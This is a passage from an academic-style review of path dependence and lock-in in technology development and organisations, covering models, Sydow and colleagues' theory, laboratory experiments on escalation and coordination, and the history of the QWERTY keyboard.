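Pich and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew precise rules for choosing among the three. *Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) offered a rough guide based on cost.

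| | Learning is cheap | Learning is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Parallel trials are cheap** | Do both, as with internet auctions | Run trials, as Japanese electronics firms did by launching many products at once |
| **Parallel trials are expensive** | Learn, as a flexible start-up does | Plan thoroughly and leave margins in the design, as Boeing did with the 777 |

Linear development, which tries to be right the first time, may be the best an organisation can do when every prototype costs tens of millions of dollars and redesign is also expensive, as with the Boeing 777. The first 777 to fly later went to a customer. De Meyer and colleagues also warn against running parallel trials too early in a project that is both complex and poorly understood, because an unnoticed factor can make the results meaningless, and they suggest learning first.

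Their main cautionary case is Circored, a process that uses hot hydrogen to turn iron ore into iron briquettes. Cleveland Cliffs, an American mining company, and Lurgi, a German engineering firm, began building the first plant in 1997, with detailed lists of risks and planned responses. Few of the listed problems occurred, but unexpected ones kept arising. The companies replaced the project's leaders in spring 2000, and the plant was running successfully in March 2001. The case shows that a careful plan can miss most of the problems that arise, but not that another approach would have cost less. Building several full-size plants to find out would have been very expensive, and rival technologies failed altogether.

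### Forecasts and the Collingridge dilemma

Some effects of a technology appear only once many people use it, so no prototype can reveal them. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and society that controlling it is slow and expensive. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024, *Failed technology management*).

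The dilemma applies to linear, iterative and parallel development, since none of them can test for effects that do not exist yet. An organisation can, however, influence how expensive later change will be, in the two-design example by keeping *S* small. CSPO's *The Challenge of Path Dependency and the Need for Anticipatory Governance*, an abstract for a talk, concludes that path dependence makes early and broad assessment of technologies more necessary. That is reasonable, but early assessment has to be done when people know least about a technology's effects.

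Scholars of foresight, the organised study of possible futures, doubt that the usual forecasting exercises are adequate for this. *Cultivating strategic foresight in practice* describes them as annual rituals in many organisations, centred on managers and carried out as separate steps in a set order. It recommends relying instead on the everyday conversations of the people who build the products. Its evidence, from 26 interviews and 20 observations at three British software firms, shows how such conversations help or get blocked, but not whether they lead to better forecasts.

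Path dependence can also affect the forecast itself. Könnölä (2006), in *Escaping Path Dependence*, lists three habits of established organisations: they optimise what they already make, value routine and conformity, and project past experience into future plans. If a foresight team inside such an organisation does the same, its exercise will strengthen the commitment to the existing system. Könnölä suggests inviting outsiders, developing rival visions of the future, and involving the people who will make the decisions. A Nordic project on hydrogen energy had trouble involving decision-makers because the policymakers it invited paid too little attention. Könnölä helped to run several of the exercises in the dissertation, so it explains well how they work, but it does not compare the organisations that used them with organisations that did not.

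Van der Duin and colleagues describe a costly forecast that nobody revisited. In the late twentieth century, television makers tried to make the cathode-ray tube thinner. One large manufacturer spent about a billion euros on this, but by the time it could mass-produce thin sets, liquid-crystal screens had overtaken them. Another group in the same company was developing liquid-crystal screens, but for displaying text. The picture on these screens was at first much worse than the tube's, so a single comparison at the start would have favoured the tube, just as the first adopter in Arthur's payoff table prefers A. The company had in effect already paid for its second design, and needed only to repeat the comparison every year or so.

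### The case for committing early

Testing both designs in the example saved only 5, so committing early is better if it brings a benefit worth more than 5. Suppose a supplier offers to build a special production line that cuts the cost of A by 20, but only for a customer that has already committed to A. Committing now then costs 70 on average, compared with 85 for testing both.

Pankaj Ghemawat, a scholar of business strategy, built the 1991 book *Commitment* around this kind of reasoning. He argues that strategies last because they involve choices that are hard to reverse, though he also tells managers to weigh the value of flexibility. A supplier will invest in special tools for a customer that cannot easily leave, and a rival may stay out of a market where a firm has built a plant that is useless for anything else. Both respond this way only because leaving would be expensive for the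 customer or the firm. The hospital in Ercole's model could not get its doctors to change how they worked because it had no similar way to bind itself. An organisation therefore cannot persuade its partners that it will stay while keeping all its options open.

Large projects also need early decisions to coordinate the work. In his 1962 comment, Scherer imagined engineers trying to fit a 12-cubic-foot navigation system into 9 cubic feet of airframe. He thought most engineers work better with specific goals, even if the goals later change. Parallel designs divide the best engineers among several efforts, and he had seen managers with too many alternatives become unable to decide. An organisation that settles on one design can also spread the cost of tools and training over more units.

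Scherer also doubted that development is as unpredictable as Klein believed. One fighter, which he thought was probably among Klein's six, had four engines in succession, but its planners knew from the beginning that it might use any of them. He guessed that technical difficulties both unforeseeable and unavoidable caused less than 30% of the departures from planned time and cost. He attributed the rest to causes such as optimistic estimates meant to sell a programme, shortages of money, slow decisions, and officials who changed the plan to get better performance. If he was right, honest estimates and stable requirements would do more good than extra prototypes. Klein replied that problems often look foreseeable afterwards, and that nobody knows beforehand which estimates to discount and by how much. This is a good reply, but both relied on judgement for the size of the effect.

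The two-design example gives the conditions under which each side is right. If switching later would cost too much to consider, carrying a second design pays when

¼ × *g* × (1 − *ρ*) > *t* + *e*

where *g* is the gap between the cheap and the expensive outcome, *ρ* is the correlation between the two designs' costs, *t* is the price of the extra prototype, and *e* is whatever early commitment would have gained, such as the supplier's discount or an earlier delivery. In the original example, the left side is 15 and *t* is 10, so *e* has to be below 5.

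The left side is large for ambitious projects whose candidate designs work on different principles, and small for a bridge or for a ship made of familiar parts. The right side is large when prototypes are expensive, when partners need assurance before they invest, or when a war makes every month valuable and managers cannot run the tests side by side. Glennan (1965), in *Issues in the Choice of Development Policies*, concluded from studies of Air Force and other government projects that no single policy suits them all.

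The answer can also differ between parts of the same project, which a fully linear process does not allow for. Scherer agreed with Klein that nobody should put tight limits on a jet engine with a radically new compressor until the compressor has been shown to work. Klein accepted that engineers must then settle the air intake, the mountings and many other details before the engine can go into an aircraft. They disagreed mostly about how much of development comes before that point.

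The conditions also suggest that a linear process and lock-in could occur together without one causing the other. A sponsor may choose a linear process because early tests are too expensive, and later be stuck with its early choices because changing them is also too expensive.

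## The theory of path dependence inside organisations

The models so far describe either a market of independent buyers or a single decision-maker comparing costs. Neither fits an organisation, whose members work within rules and habits, compete for budgets and influence, and take orders. Since a chief executive can order a change, it is not obvious why an organisation would ever get stuck with an early choice.

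In 2009, Sydow and colleagues proposed a theory of path dependence in organisations. They adapted Arthur's central idea, that feedback narrows the choice, because organisations may be slower than markets to correct mistakes. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued that a poor practice can survive longer than it would in a market when goals are complex and results are hard to trace to their causes.

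As an example, a made-up city council has 20 departments, each with its own way of handling applications and complaints. The housing and planning departments buy a software platform for this work, and other departments follow over the next few years.

### Three phases

The first phase, preformation, is open, and nobody can predict the outcome. But the options are already limited, unlike in Arthur's model. The council's purchasing rules, existing computers and staff habits all shorten the list of platforms it will consider. Sydow and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a path begin with a small, random event. Some paths start with a deliberate strategy, such as Matsushita's agreement with Hollywood studios to supply films on VHS cassettes. A path can start either way, as long as the consequences go beyond what anyone could foresee.

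The first phase ends at a "critical juncture", when a choice sets off self-reinforcing feedback. For the council, this probably happens when a third department chooses the platform because housing and planning already have it, rather than when those two departments buy it.

In the second phase, formation, the feedback makes the first choice harder and harder to reverse. Departments can still choose something else, though fewer do. In the third phase, lock-in, the pattern is fixed and even newcomers have to adopt it, so a new department gets the platform whatever its manager thinks of it.

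### Four mechanisms

Coordination effects arise because people who follow the same rules can anticipate one another. Suppose each department on a platform saves 10 hours a month for every other department that uses it, because they no longer retype each other's records. Then a rival platform appears that, apart from this effect, would save each department 50 more hours a month. If three departments use the old platform, a fourth would gain 50 hours and lose 30 by choosing the rival, so it does. If ten use the old platform, an eleventh would lose 100 hours by choosing the rival, so it joins them. Yet every department would gain if they all moved together. Sydow and colleagues cite Polaroid and newspaper publishers as firms that could not abandon routines their members had adapted to each other.

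Complementarity effects arise when two things are worth more together than apart, or K(x + y) > K(x) + K(y), where K is their value. Suppose the platform alone saves the council 1,000 hours a month and a new payment system alone saves 300, but together they save 1,600 because payments use the platform's case numbers. If the council replaced the platform with one that did not work with the payment system, it would lose the extra 300 hours. The feedback starts when the council chooses its next system, perhaps for reporting, on the grounds that it works with the first two. Each such purchase increases what the council would lose by later moving to an incompatible platform.

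Learning effects make a practised method faster than an unfamiliar one. Suppose a clerk takes 60 minutes over the first case on the platform and a minute less over each later one, levelling off at 20 minutes. A rival platform also starts at 60 minutes and improves at the same rate, but levels off at 15. A new clerk should start on the rival. An experienced clerk who has reached 20 minutes a case would lose 820 minutes by switching before regaining that speed. The loss from switching grows with each of the first 40 cases on the old platform and then stops growing. Sydow and colleagues accept that learning curves flatten, but they describe a second effect that can continue afterwards. Organisations tend to reward people for improving existing practices, so fewer and fewer people look for alternatives.

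Adaptive expectation effects arise because people's preferences depend on what they expect others to prefer. Clerks take courses in the platform because they expect the council to keep it. Managers who like the rival stay quiet because they do not want to be remembered for backing a failure. Expectations can also confirm themselves. The management writer Douglas McGregor described managers who assume that workers are lazy and control them tightly. The workers become passive, and the managers feel proved right. Council managers who believe their clerks cannot cope with new software may similarly give them no time to try any.

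The four mechanisms often work together. Sydow and colleagues do not count uncertainty, complexity or the distribution of power among them. These may help feedback to develop, but do not themselves make an option more attractive each time someone uses it.

### Orders, corridors and inefficiency

The chief executive could solve the council's coordination problem by ordering every department to move on the same day. But the order would not retrain clerks or rebuild the payment system, and it might not persuade anyone that the rival will last. Managers also control less than the organisation chart suggests, because much of the work depends on informal arrangements that they cannot see.

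In *Can hierarchy hold back the dynamics of self-reinforcing processes?*, Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau (2019) simulated agents subject to both formal rules and self-reinforcing feedback to see which would prevail. The rules mostly prevailed at first, but their influence faded and the feedback led to lock-in. Steep hierarchies and strong leadership delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. The simulation shows that feedback can overcome formal rules under the modellers' assumptions, but not how often this happens in real organisations. Field evidence is hard to collect because a researcher might have to watch an organisation for years without knowing whether it would lock in at all (Sydow et al., 2020).

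Sydow and colleagues compare organisational lock-in to a corridor because orders and personal judgement still have some effect. The underlying pattern is fixed, but people vary how they carry it out. Council offices could design their own templates or keep private spreadsheets, but every case would still pass through the platform. The limits may lie in beliefs, norms or resources. Clerks may be unable to picture another way of working, think it improper to bypass the platform, or have no money for a replacement. Most cases probably combine these limits.

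In 2020 Sydow and colleagues added that a locked-in pattern survives only because members keep repeating it. They said that increasing returns no longer operate at this stage, and that the pattern persists because other practices have adapted to it. Their example is Blagoev and Schreyögg's (2019) study of an organisation with extremely long working hours, where recruitment, project pricing and meeting times had all come to depend on those hours. Yet they also describe this spread as self-reinforcing, since each practice that adapts strengthens the rest. Increasing returns can have ended while the spread reinforces itself only if the original feedback has stopped and a second has replaced it.

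Sydow and colleagues include potential inefficiency in their definition, but they do not claim that a path is always harmful. Strategy researchers value abilities that a firm has built up over a long time because rivals find them hard to copy. According to the 2020 article, these abilities remain valuable as long as circumstances stay the same.

Calling the platform inefficient also requires a stated standard of comparison, because it may suit the finance department but annoy people applying for housing. However, potential inefficiency is a weak criterion. Sydow and colleagues hold that rigidity always carries this risk, so the criterion cannot exclude any locked-in organisation.

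### The three-part test

To support a claim of path dependence, a researcher works backwards through the phases.

1. Show that the organisation persists with a practice, and that it is unable to pursue at least one better alternative. If the harm lies in the future, the researcher cannot prove this and has to argue for it.
2. Identify the self-reinforcing mechanism or mechanisms behind the persistence. If there are none, the claim fails.
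3. Find the event that probably set the process going, and the critical juncture at which the feedback began.

An old platform, unhappy staff and an expensive quotation for a replacement would not be enough to show path dependence. The researcher would also need to know why successive departments chose as they did, which would require records covering many years. Memory is a poor substitute for these records because most of the people involved do not know what the triggering event was.

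The second part matters most for linear development, because a signed contract alone may explain why a project keeps its design. Any feedback may run between projects, for example if each project chooses the same supplier because the previous one did. A researcher who studies only one project can easily miss this feedback.

Rixen and Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, compared the original concept with its use in research on institutions. They concluded that true path dependence is rarer than empirical researchers claim, and that diagnosing it too readily hides other explanations of change.

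### Can a case study prove it?

Vergne and Durand doubt that even good records would be enough to establish path dependence. In *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, they define it more strictly than Sydow and colleagues do. They require starting conditions with very little influence on the result, a trigger that is unpredictable, unintended and somewhat random, self-reinforcing feedback, and a lock-in that only an outside shock can end.

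In *Chance and necessity revisited*, an early draft of the critique, Vergne describes three obstacles to showing path dependence in a real case. Researchers must prove that chance selected the path, that the effect persists in the long run, and, if they claim the path is inferior, that another path would have been better. The last proof requires comparing the actual world with one that never existed.

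Vergne illustrates the first obstacle with strings of digits. In an organisation, a 1 could stand for a department that chooses the platform and a 0 for one that chooses the rival. Twenty 1s in a row are as likely to come from coin tosses as any other particular string of twenty, at about one in a million, but anyone who saw them would suspect a cause, such as a very good salesperson. In Arthur's model, lock-in begins when chance has put one technology far enough ahead, and a lopsided record is the kind that looks least like chance. Vergne also notes that Arthur's payoff table, which has no randomness, shows lock-in without path dependence.

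Vergne and Durand therefore prefer methods in which the researcher controls the conditions. Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, reply that the researcher then chooses the starting conditions, the amount of chance and the strength of the feedback, and that these choices are as subjective as a historian's interpretation. Their objection is partly right, though other researchers can at least change a simulation's settings and see whether the result holds.

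Sydow and colleagues did not answer this critique in their 2020 replies to objections. They recommended simulations and experiments for studying the first phase because, to their knowledge, nobody had simulated how feedback starts. Their 2009 theory partly answers the critique because it allows deliberate triggers, so researchers need not prove that chance selected the path. They still have to show that people did not foresee the result, and minutes and letters may provide that evidence. The first part of the test also requires a better alternative, so researchers still have to judge what would have happened in a world that never existed.

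### Path creation

Garud and colleagues object that people seem to have no influence in path dependence as Vergne and Durand define it. Accidents put people on a path, feedback keeps them there, and they wait for a shock to release them. Garud and colleagues instead propose path creation, the view that people deliberately shape and redirect paths while the paths are still forming.

| Element | Path dependence, as Vergne and Durand define it | Path creation |
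|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Given | People choose which parts of the past to build on |
| Unexpected events | Random, and from outside | Situations that people can put to use |
| Self-reinforcing mechanisms | Given | People also start and steer them |
| Lock-in | Lasts until an outside shock | A temporary pause in a continuing process |

An organisation can create reinforcing mechanisms on purpose, as Sun Microsystems did when it set up several to promote its programming language Java. Garud and colleagues also question how an outsider could separate luck from skill. Pfizer's researchers noticed that a drug for high blood pressure had a side effect on erections, which led to Viagra. Vergne and Durand call the company lucky, but its staff may have been looking carefully for side effects, in which case the discovery was not an accident.

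The two views can describe the same events. Suppose the software company had given housing and planning the platform for free, expecting the other departments to follow. The company would have created a path, and the council would have drifted onto it without noticing. Garud and colleagues nevertheless keep the two views separate. They think path dependence suits managers who look at a process from outside, and path creation suits the people trying to shape it from within.

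In 2020 Sydow and colleagues replied that people act in all three phases of path dependence, though with less and less room to do so. They also objected to the word "path" in "path creation". They argued that if 3M's Post-it note, an early example of path creation, counts as a path, then almost any new product does. In their view, a pattern becomes a path only when self-reinforcing feedback makes people dependent on it.

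This deals with the Post-it note but not with Java, where the feedback was the goal. Their definition refers to unintended consequences, so it has to specify whose intentions count. The evidence for path creation also has a weakness, because firms whose attempts failed are less likely to become examples. Garud and colleagues recommend following people's decisions in real time, which would help with both this problem and hindsight.

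### Breaking a path

An organisation can leave a path without planning to. A crisis may disrupt the organisation, new staff may never fully absorb the old ways, or the exit may result from decisions made for other reasons, as when Intel left the memory-chip business. But a firm that waits for this to happen may go bankrupt first.

Deliberate path breaking means restoring a real choice to an organisation that was locked in. Sydow and colleagues require at least one additional course of action that is better than the present one. They acknowledge that the idea looks contradictory, because if lock-in means that people have lost the power to choose, they cannot choose to leave the path.

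They propose bringing in a perspective from outside the path. An outsider, or members who step back from daily work, can ask why the council does things this way and which mechanism keeps it doing so. Sometimes making hidden assumptions explicit is enough. For organisations that resist such questions, they describe the "paradoxical intervention", in which an adviser asks for more of the unwanted behaviour. The adviser might tell the council to put even its lunch orders through the platform, so that it can defy the advice only by using the platform less.

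Treating lock-in as dependent on a person's position resolves the paradox. A clerk in the housing department may have no choice of platform even though the chief executive does. A researcher who claims that an organisation is locked in therefore needs to say who was unable to switch.

The next step is to interrupt the mechanism that sustains the path, because understanding the path does not by itself change the benefits of each option. Where coordination effects dominate, people will move if they are confident that the others will, and a firm common date may be enough. Learning effects are harder to undo because skill with one system does not transfer easily to another, so the organisation has to support the new option until it catches up. At the council, this means allowing each clerk 820 extra minutes, or nearly 14 hours, which the rival system makes up by the clerk's 207th case. A trial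 of only 40 cases would show the rival taking 40.5 minutes on average against 20, and the council would probably reject it. But if each clerk had fewer than 207 cases left before both systems became obsolete, keeping the old one would be right.

The 2009 article does not work out remedies for the other two mechanisms. By the same reasoning, overcoming complementarity effects would mean replacing several connected systems together, which would require a larger subsidy.

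By 2020 Sydow and colleagues were more cautious, arguing that an outside view or a shock only creates an opening for change, and that people under threat may hold on to the old pattern more tightly. Replacing the chief executive makes this reaction less likely but is no guarantee. They also distinguish breaking a path from extending it. Chip makers extended theirs when they failed to develop an entirely new way of printing circuits in time and improved the old one instead.

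They expect better alternatives to appear more often at the edges of an organisation than at its centre, and they expect its surroundings to matter too. They cite Jing and Benner (2016), who compared Chinese makers of military equipment that were converting to civilian production in two regions. The firms in the region with more varied institutions found it much easier to leave their old path.

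## Laboratory experiments on early choices

Laboratory experiments offer the control over conditions that Vergne and Durand wanted, but the results depend a good deal on the task. Small groups choosing between platforms usually left the worse one, while many individuals and pairs stuck with a choice or routine after it was no longer the best.

### Platforms with a head start

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested the QWERTY story in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain then worked, eighty participants played in groups of four, and each market lasted 15 periods. For the first third of each market, only one platform was open, usually the inferior one. Then a rival opened and participants could choose between the two.

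In sixty such markets, the group always ended up on one platform, never the inferior one. When the better platform arrived late and charged more, it still had 90% of the market after four periods. When the inferior platform arrived late, its novelty lasted only two periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) agreed that the theory should probably be abandoned, except perhaps for languages, where switching is truly difficult.

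This claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the game made it easy to leave the worse platform. Each group had four players, two of each type, like buyers and sellers, and a platform paid a player more if it attracted players of the opposite type. In one version, after access fees, each player earned 9 points a period if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. A player who moved to the better platform alone earned 1. Someone who moved in the sixth period and was joined by the others in the seventh would therefore lose 6 points once and then gain 2 in each of the nine remaining periods. If one player of each type moved together, they would lose nothing, because each would still earn 7.

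The payoffs in each period also depended only on which platforms people were on in that period. The early monopoly produced no practised users, no accessories and no charge for leaving. Bozzo (2009), in a blog post, objected that such payoffs leave out learning by doing and the products developed around a platform, and that payoffs like Arthur's could easily produce lock-in. The objection is sound. Arthur's adopters can never switch, whereas these players could switch every period. The experiment shows that a head start is not enough to cause lock-in when nothing accumulates during it.

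*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), a follow-up study, also found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality, even where theory allowed both to survive.

### One changed payoff

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the 2009 experiment with 108 Norwegian business students. In three sessions they used the original software and payoffs and got the original result. In the other three they raised one number in each payoff table. In the version described above, a player on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type, and no one else of their own type, now earned 19 points instead of 8.

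Coordination broke down after the change, although in theory the change should not have mattered. A seller who found the two buyers on a platform already did best by joining them, and an arrangement with only one seller there cannot last, because the other seller earns 1 elsewhere and would earn 7 by switching. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the better platform in the last ten periods of the sessions.

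| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse and more expensive to use | 93% | 24% |
| Worse and cheaper to use | 98% | 33% |
| Better and cheaper to use | 99% | 51% |

According to a leading theory of such games, coordination may fail when the better option is also the riskier one. This cannot explain the result in the first row, where the better platform was still the safer choice after the change.

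Heggedal and Helland also found that the head start mattered, contrary to the earlier result. The difference between the first and third rows is statistically significant in both columns, though it is only about six points with the original payoffs. The platforms in those rows differ in price as well as quality, but price alone had no significant effect.

Even so, the groups did not lock in to the worse platform or settle on any other outcome. With the raised payoff, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next in the final market, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The explanation that best fits the data is that players repeated whatever had paid them well before. This reinforced individual choices but kept splitting the groups, because anyone who had once been the lone seller had a reason to go back.

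### When changing costs something

*Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, by Ballard and Boosey, describes an experiment in which players had to pay to change platforms. Two players, who might stand for two divisions of a firm, each had two platforms to choose from. They knew that two of the four combinations worked, but not which ones, and they could not talk. If their combination failed, exactly one of them had to switch to make it work. If both switched, both paid and they still did not match. Each player therefore had a reason to wait for the other.

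When a working combination always succeeded, higher switching costs made players less willing to switch in the first period. When a working combination could fail by chance, any switching cost discouraged early switching, but a large cost discouraged it no more than a small one. Under this uncertainty, pairs also found a working combination more slowly and less often, and some abandoned a good one after a run of bad luck. This last finding complicates the advice to keep options open, because people who test an uncertain option may also give up on it too soon. Because the switching cost did not grow with use, the experiment tested the effect of a high cost of change, not path dependence in the strict sense.

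People can also stick with an old choice because they fear being the odd one out. In *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017), participants' preferences changed over time, but they were under pressure to do what the majority did. Groups kept the old behaviour even though everybody knew that almost everyone now disliked it. Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) put more weight on ignorance in *'Everybody's doing it'*, finding that bad norms persist when people are unsure what others prefer. The two findings imply different remedies for the council managers who keep quiet about a rival software platform. A staff survey would be enough if the managers merely don't know that their colleagues agree. If they do know, someone may have to protect or reward the first to speak up.

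### A better provider hidden in the details

Koch, Eisend and Petermann tested individuals rather than groups in *Complexity, Decision-Making and Cognitive Path Dependency*, a conference paper that preceded their 2009 article. Each of 27 students chose among four mobile phone providers 25 times in a row, with up to 60 seconds for each choice. They could look up prices, their own expected usage and the cost of changing provider for the current round and the next four.

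Provider A was cheapest at first. Its visible charges, such as the basic fee, kept falling, while its charge for mobile internet rose. From round 17, provider B was cheaper overall. The cost of switching providers rose throughout and exceeded the budget after round 20, so anyone still with A could no longer switch.

Twelve students saw the prices under three headings, while the other 15 saw the same prices split among seven headings, with the same totals.

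| | Three headings | Seven headings |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to B in time | 11 of 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Best choices in the first 20 rounds | 18.3 | 15.1 |
| Share of look-ups about the current round | 36% | 69% |
| Mentioned the decisive charge in rounds 17 to 20 | 91% | 52% |

The last row comes from short explanations students gave after each decision. Students with more headings focused mostly on the present, although the screen showed the future prices that would have warned them.

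This is a large effect, but Koch and colleagues accept that the groups were small and that the four-round window was arbitrary. A longer window might have let the slower group catch up. The software also kept the previous choice whenever time ran out, which favoured staying with that choice, especially for people with more to read.

It is also doubtful that the experiment contains path dependence in the strict sense. Provider A's prices fell and the cost of leaving rose on a fixed timetable, whatever the student had chosen, so using A did not make A more attractive. Students with more to read noticed too late that leaving was becoming more expensive. A project manager is in a similar position when they learn of a better design while the cost of changing rises with the schedule, so the result may be more relevant to linear development than to increasing returns.

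### Teams that keep a routine

The clearest laboratory evidence that early experience can have a lasting effect on later choices comes from a card game. In *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, Egidi and Narduzzo (1997) used Target the Two, in which two players cooperate to put the two of hearts in a marked position on the board. They take turns swapping one of six cards and may not speak. One player can swap with the marked position only if the cards match in colour, and the other only if they match in number. Each move costs the pair money.

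When a hand needs more than one change to the marked card, there are two good strategies. In one, the colour player puts a card in place first and the number player finishes, and in the other they swap roles. Of the 120 possible deals of this kind, 54 favour each strategy and 12 are neutral.

In Egidi and Narduzzo's experiment, half the pairs spent their first 15 hands on deals that suited one strategy, and the other half on deals that suited its rival. All of them then played the same 27 random hands. The groups played these hands very differently, and on some deals almost all the pairs in one group used one strategy while most pairs in the other group used the opposite one. Of the 58 pairs sorted by style of play, 27 stuck almost entirely to the strategy they had learned first, and only 11 used both strategies in a well-coordinated way.

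Because the researchers chose the starting conditions, they know that training produced the difference, rather than the pairs' abilities or tastes. The mechanism is also plausibly self-reinforcing, since each hand made the familiar strategy easier to use and the partner's next move easier to guess.

Surprisingly, this rigidity did not lead to more moves. Both groups needed about 165 moves for the 27 hands. The pairs that kept one strategy took 6.0 to 6.1 moves a hand, and the flexible, well-coordinated pairs took 6.2. Flexible players could in principle do better, but when one of them picked up a card, the partner could not always tell which strategy it belonged to. Pairs with a single routine never had this problem. They played some hands badly, but the routine made up for this by preventing misunderstandings. It is fair to call these pairs locked in, but whether their behaviour was inefficient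 depends on whether a team could realistically have used both strategies without confusion.

The later study *Target-the-Two* (Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni, 2022) shows that players can stick with a familiar strategy even without a partner. At a folk music festival in southern Italy, 480 visitors played a one-person version of the game on tablets. The first 16 hands all suited the same strategy and the next 16 were random. Many players kept using that strategy when it was no longer best, including players who had mastered the first part.

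The effect of sticking to the routine depended on players' skill. Inexpert players did better if they stuck to it, because those who explored were slower and often missed the best strategy anyway. Experts who explored needed fewer moves but more time, and performed about as well overall as experts who kept to the routine. Encouraging everyone to experiment would therefore have made the weaker players worse off.

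### Commitment to a failing choice

The best-known experiment on escalation of commitment is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to act as a financial executive of an imaginary company. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while the other half read that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then read whether the chosen division had done well or badly over the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

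Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it fail gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Putting more money into a struggling division is not obviously a mistake, since it might need the research. But students who inherited the same failure from a predecessor read the same figures and gave less, so the difference must come from having made the decision. Staw attributed it to people's wish to justify themselves.

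Not all experiments have found that responsibility for a first decision increases later commitment to it. In *Escalation Bias* (1993), Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of this effect among 365 participants in seven comparisons, some of which involved advertising and product design. Sleesman and colleagues combined the results of many studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that responsibility does increase commitment on average. The effect seems real but dependent on the situation.

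In a linear development process, this evidence matters mainly for gates, the reviews where managers decide whether a project continues. If the managers who approved the project also make this decision, bad news may make them more generous with funding. Having someone else do the review costs little compared with building a prototype. However, the students in Staw's experiment made only one further decision, so the experiment cannot show whether commitment grows with each round, as a self-reinforcing mechanism would require.

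### Fixing on a design

An early design can narrow the search for solutions before anybody has spent money on it. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students problems such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a sketch of a flawed example. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the students who had seen the example included more of its features in their own designs, including its faults. In the coffee cup problem, they even copied features that the instructions had ruled out.

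A sponsor who writes requirements with last year's product in mind may influence engineers in the same way, although the experiment did not test written requirements. The experiment also lasted one sitting, so it cannot show whether fixation fades once a team builds its design and finds that it leaks.

*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), by Steven Dow and colleagues, describes the most relevant experiment on parallel development. The researchers asked 33 people to design a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and then a final version, with the same amount of time and criticism. The serial group received criticism after each prototype, while the parallel group received it after making three prototypes and again after making two more.

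The researchers then ran the final advertisements online. Those from the parallel group got more clicks and higher ratings from experts, and the prototypes behind them varied more. A likely reason is that people who had made several versions could compare the comments on them, while people with one version tried to fix it.

The serial group could revise its design after every round of criticism, so it was not following a linear process. The experiment compares parallel with iterative development, and both groups learned as they went. An earlier experiment by Dow and two colleagues, *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (2009), comes closer to testing linear development. Participants had to build a container that would protect a falling egg. Those who could test and revise successive versions did better than those who could not, and novices who tested did as well as experienced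 participants who did not.

In both experiments, a prototype took a few minutes and some cheap materials to make. This corresponds to the two-design example with the price of the extra prototype, *t*, close to zero, where nobody disputes that testing is worthwhile. The experiments, which used eggs and advertisements, therefore cannot settle Klein and Scherer's disagreement about jet engines and fighters.

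### Why the results differ

Group size does not explain who got stuck. Hossain and Morgan's groups of four escaped every time, while most of the students with seven price headings did not, even though they had nobody to persuade.

The clarity of the payoffs explains more of the difference between the experiments. The platform players had a table showing what each outcome would pay, while the card players had to discover the other strategy for themselves, and many stopped looking. Koch and colleagues provide the best evidence for this explanation, because their two groups faced identical costs and differed only in how many headings the prices were listed under. But clear payoffs are not always enough, as Heggedal and Helland found when they changed one number in a table that every player could read.

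Low switching costs probably helped the platform players too, but the evidence is indirect. Ballard and Boosey varied the cost of switching but did not let it grow with use. In the phone experiment the cost did grow, but on the same schedule for everyone. To test the strict definition, researchers would have to compare a group for whom leaving an option gets harder the more they use it with a group for whom the difficulty stays constant, and keep everything else the same. None of these experiments made this comparison.

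Short laboratory tasks cannot reproduce most of what ties an organisation to its choice. A participant has no supplier under contract, no staff trained on the old system and no career that depends on the project. The experimenter also knows from the start which option is better, whereas a firm may not find out for years. These differences suggest that lock-in is stronger in organisations than in laboratory experiments.

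Other differences suggest that organisations are less likely to get locked in than the people in these experiments. Organisations have specialists, outside advisers and months to decide, and a chief executive could have told both card players which strategy to use. The students had a minute to compare four phone contracts under seven headings. A purchasing department could have put the same figures into a spreadsheet and seen four rounds ahead that provider B would be cheaper.

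## Histories of technologies said to be locked in

Writers on path dependence keep returning to a few historical cases, and most of their disagreement is about how good the losing option was. A researcher running an experiment decides in advance which option is better, but a historian has to work it out afterwards, usually by comparing a technology that millions of people have used with one that hardly anyone has.

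### The QWERTY keyboard

The typewriter keyboard became famous among economists through a six-page article, David (1985). *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose typewriter kept jamming because its typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, clashed when struck in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to reduce the jams, and in 1873 his partner placed the manufacturing rights with Remington, the arms maker. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other inventors were building typewriters without typebars. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

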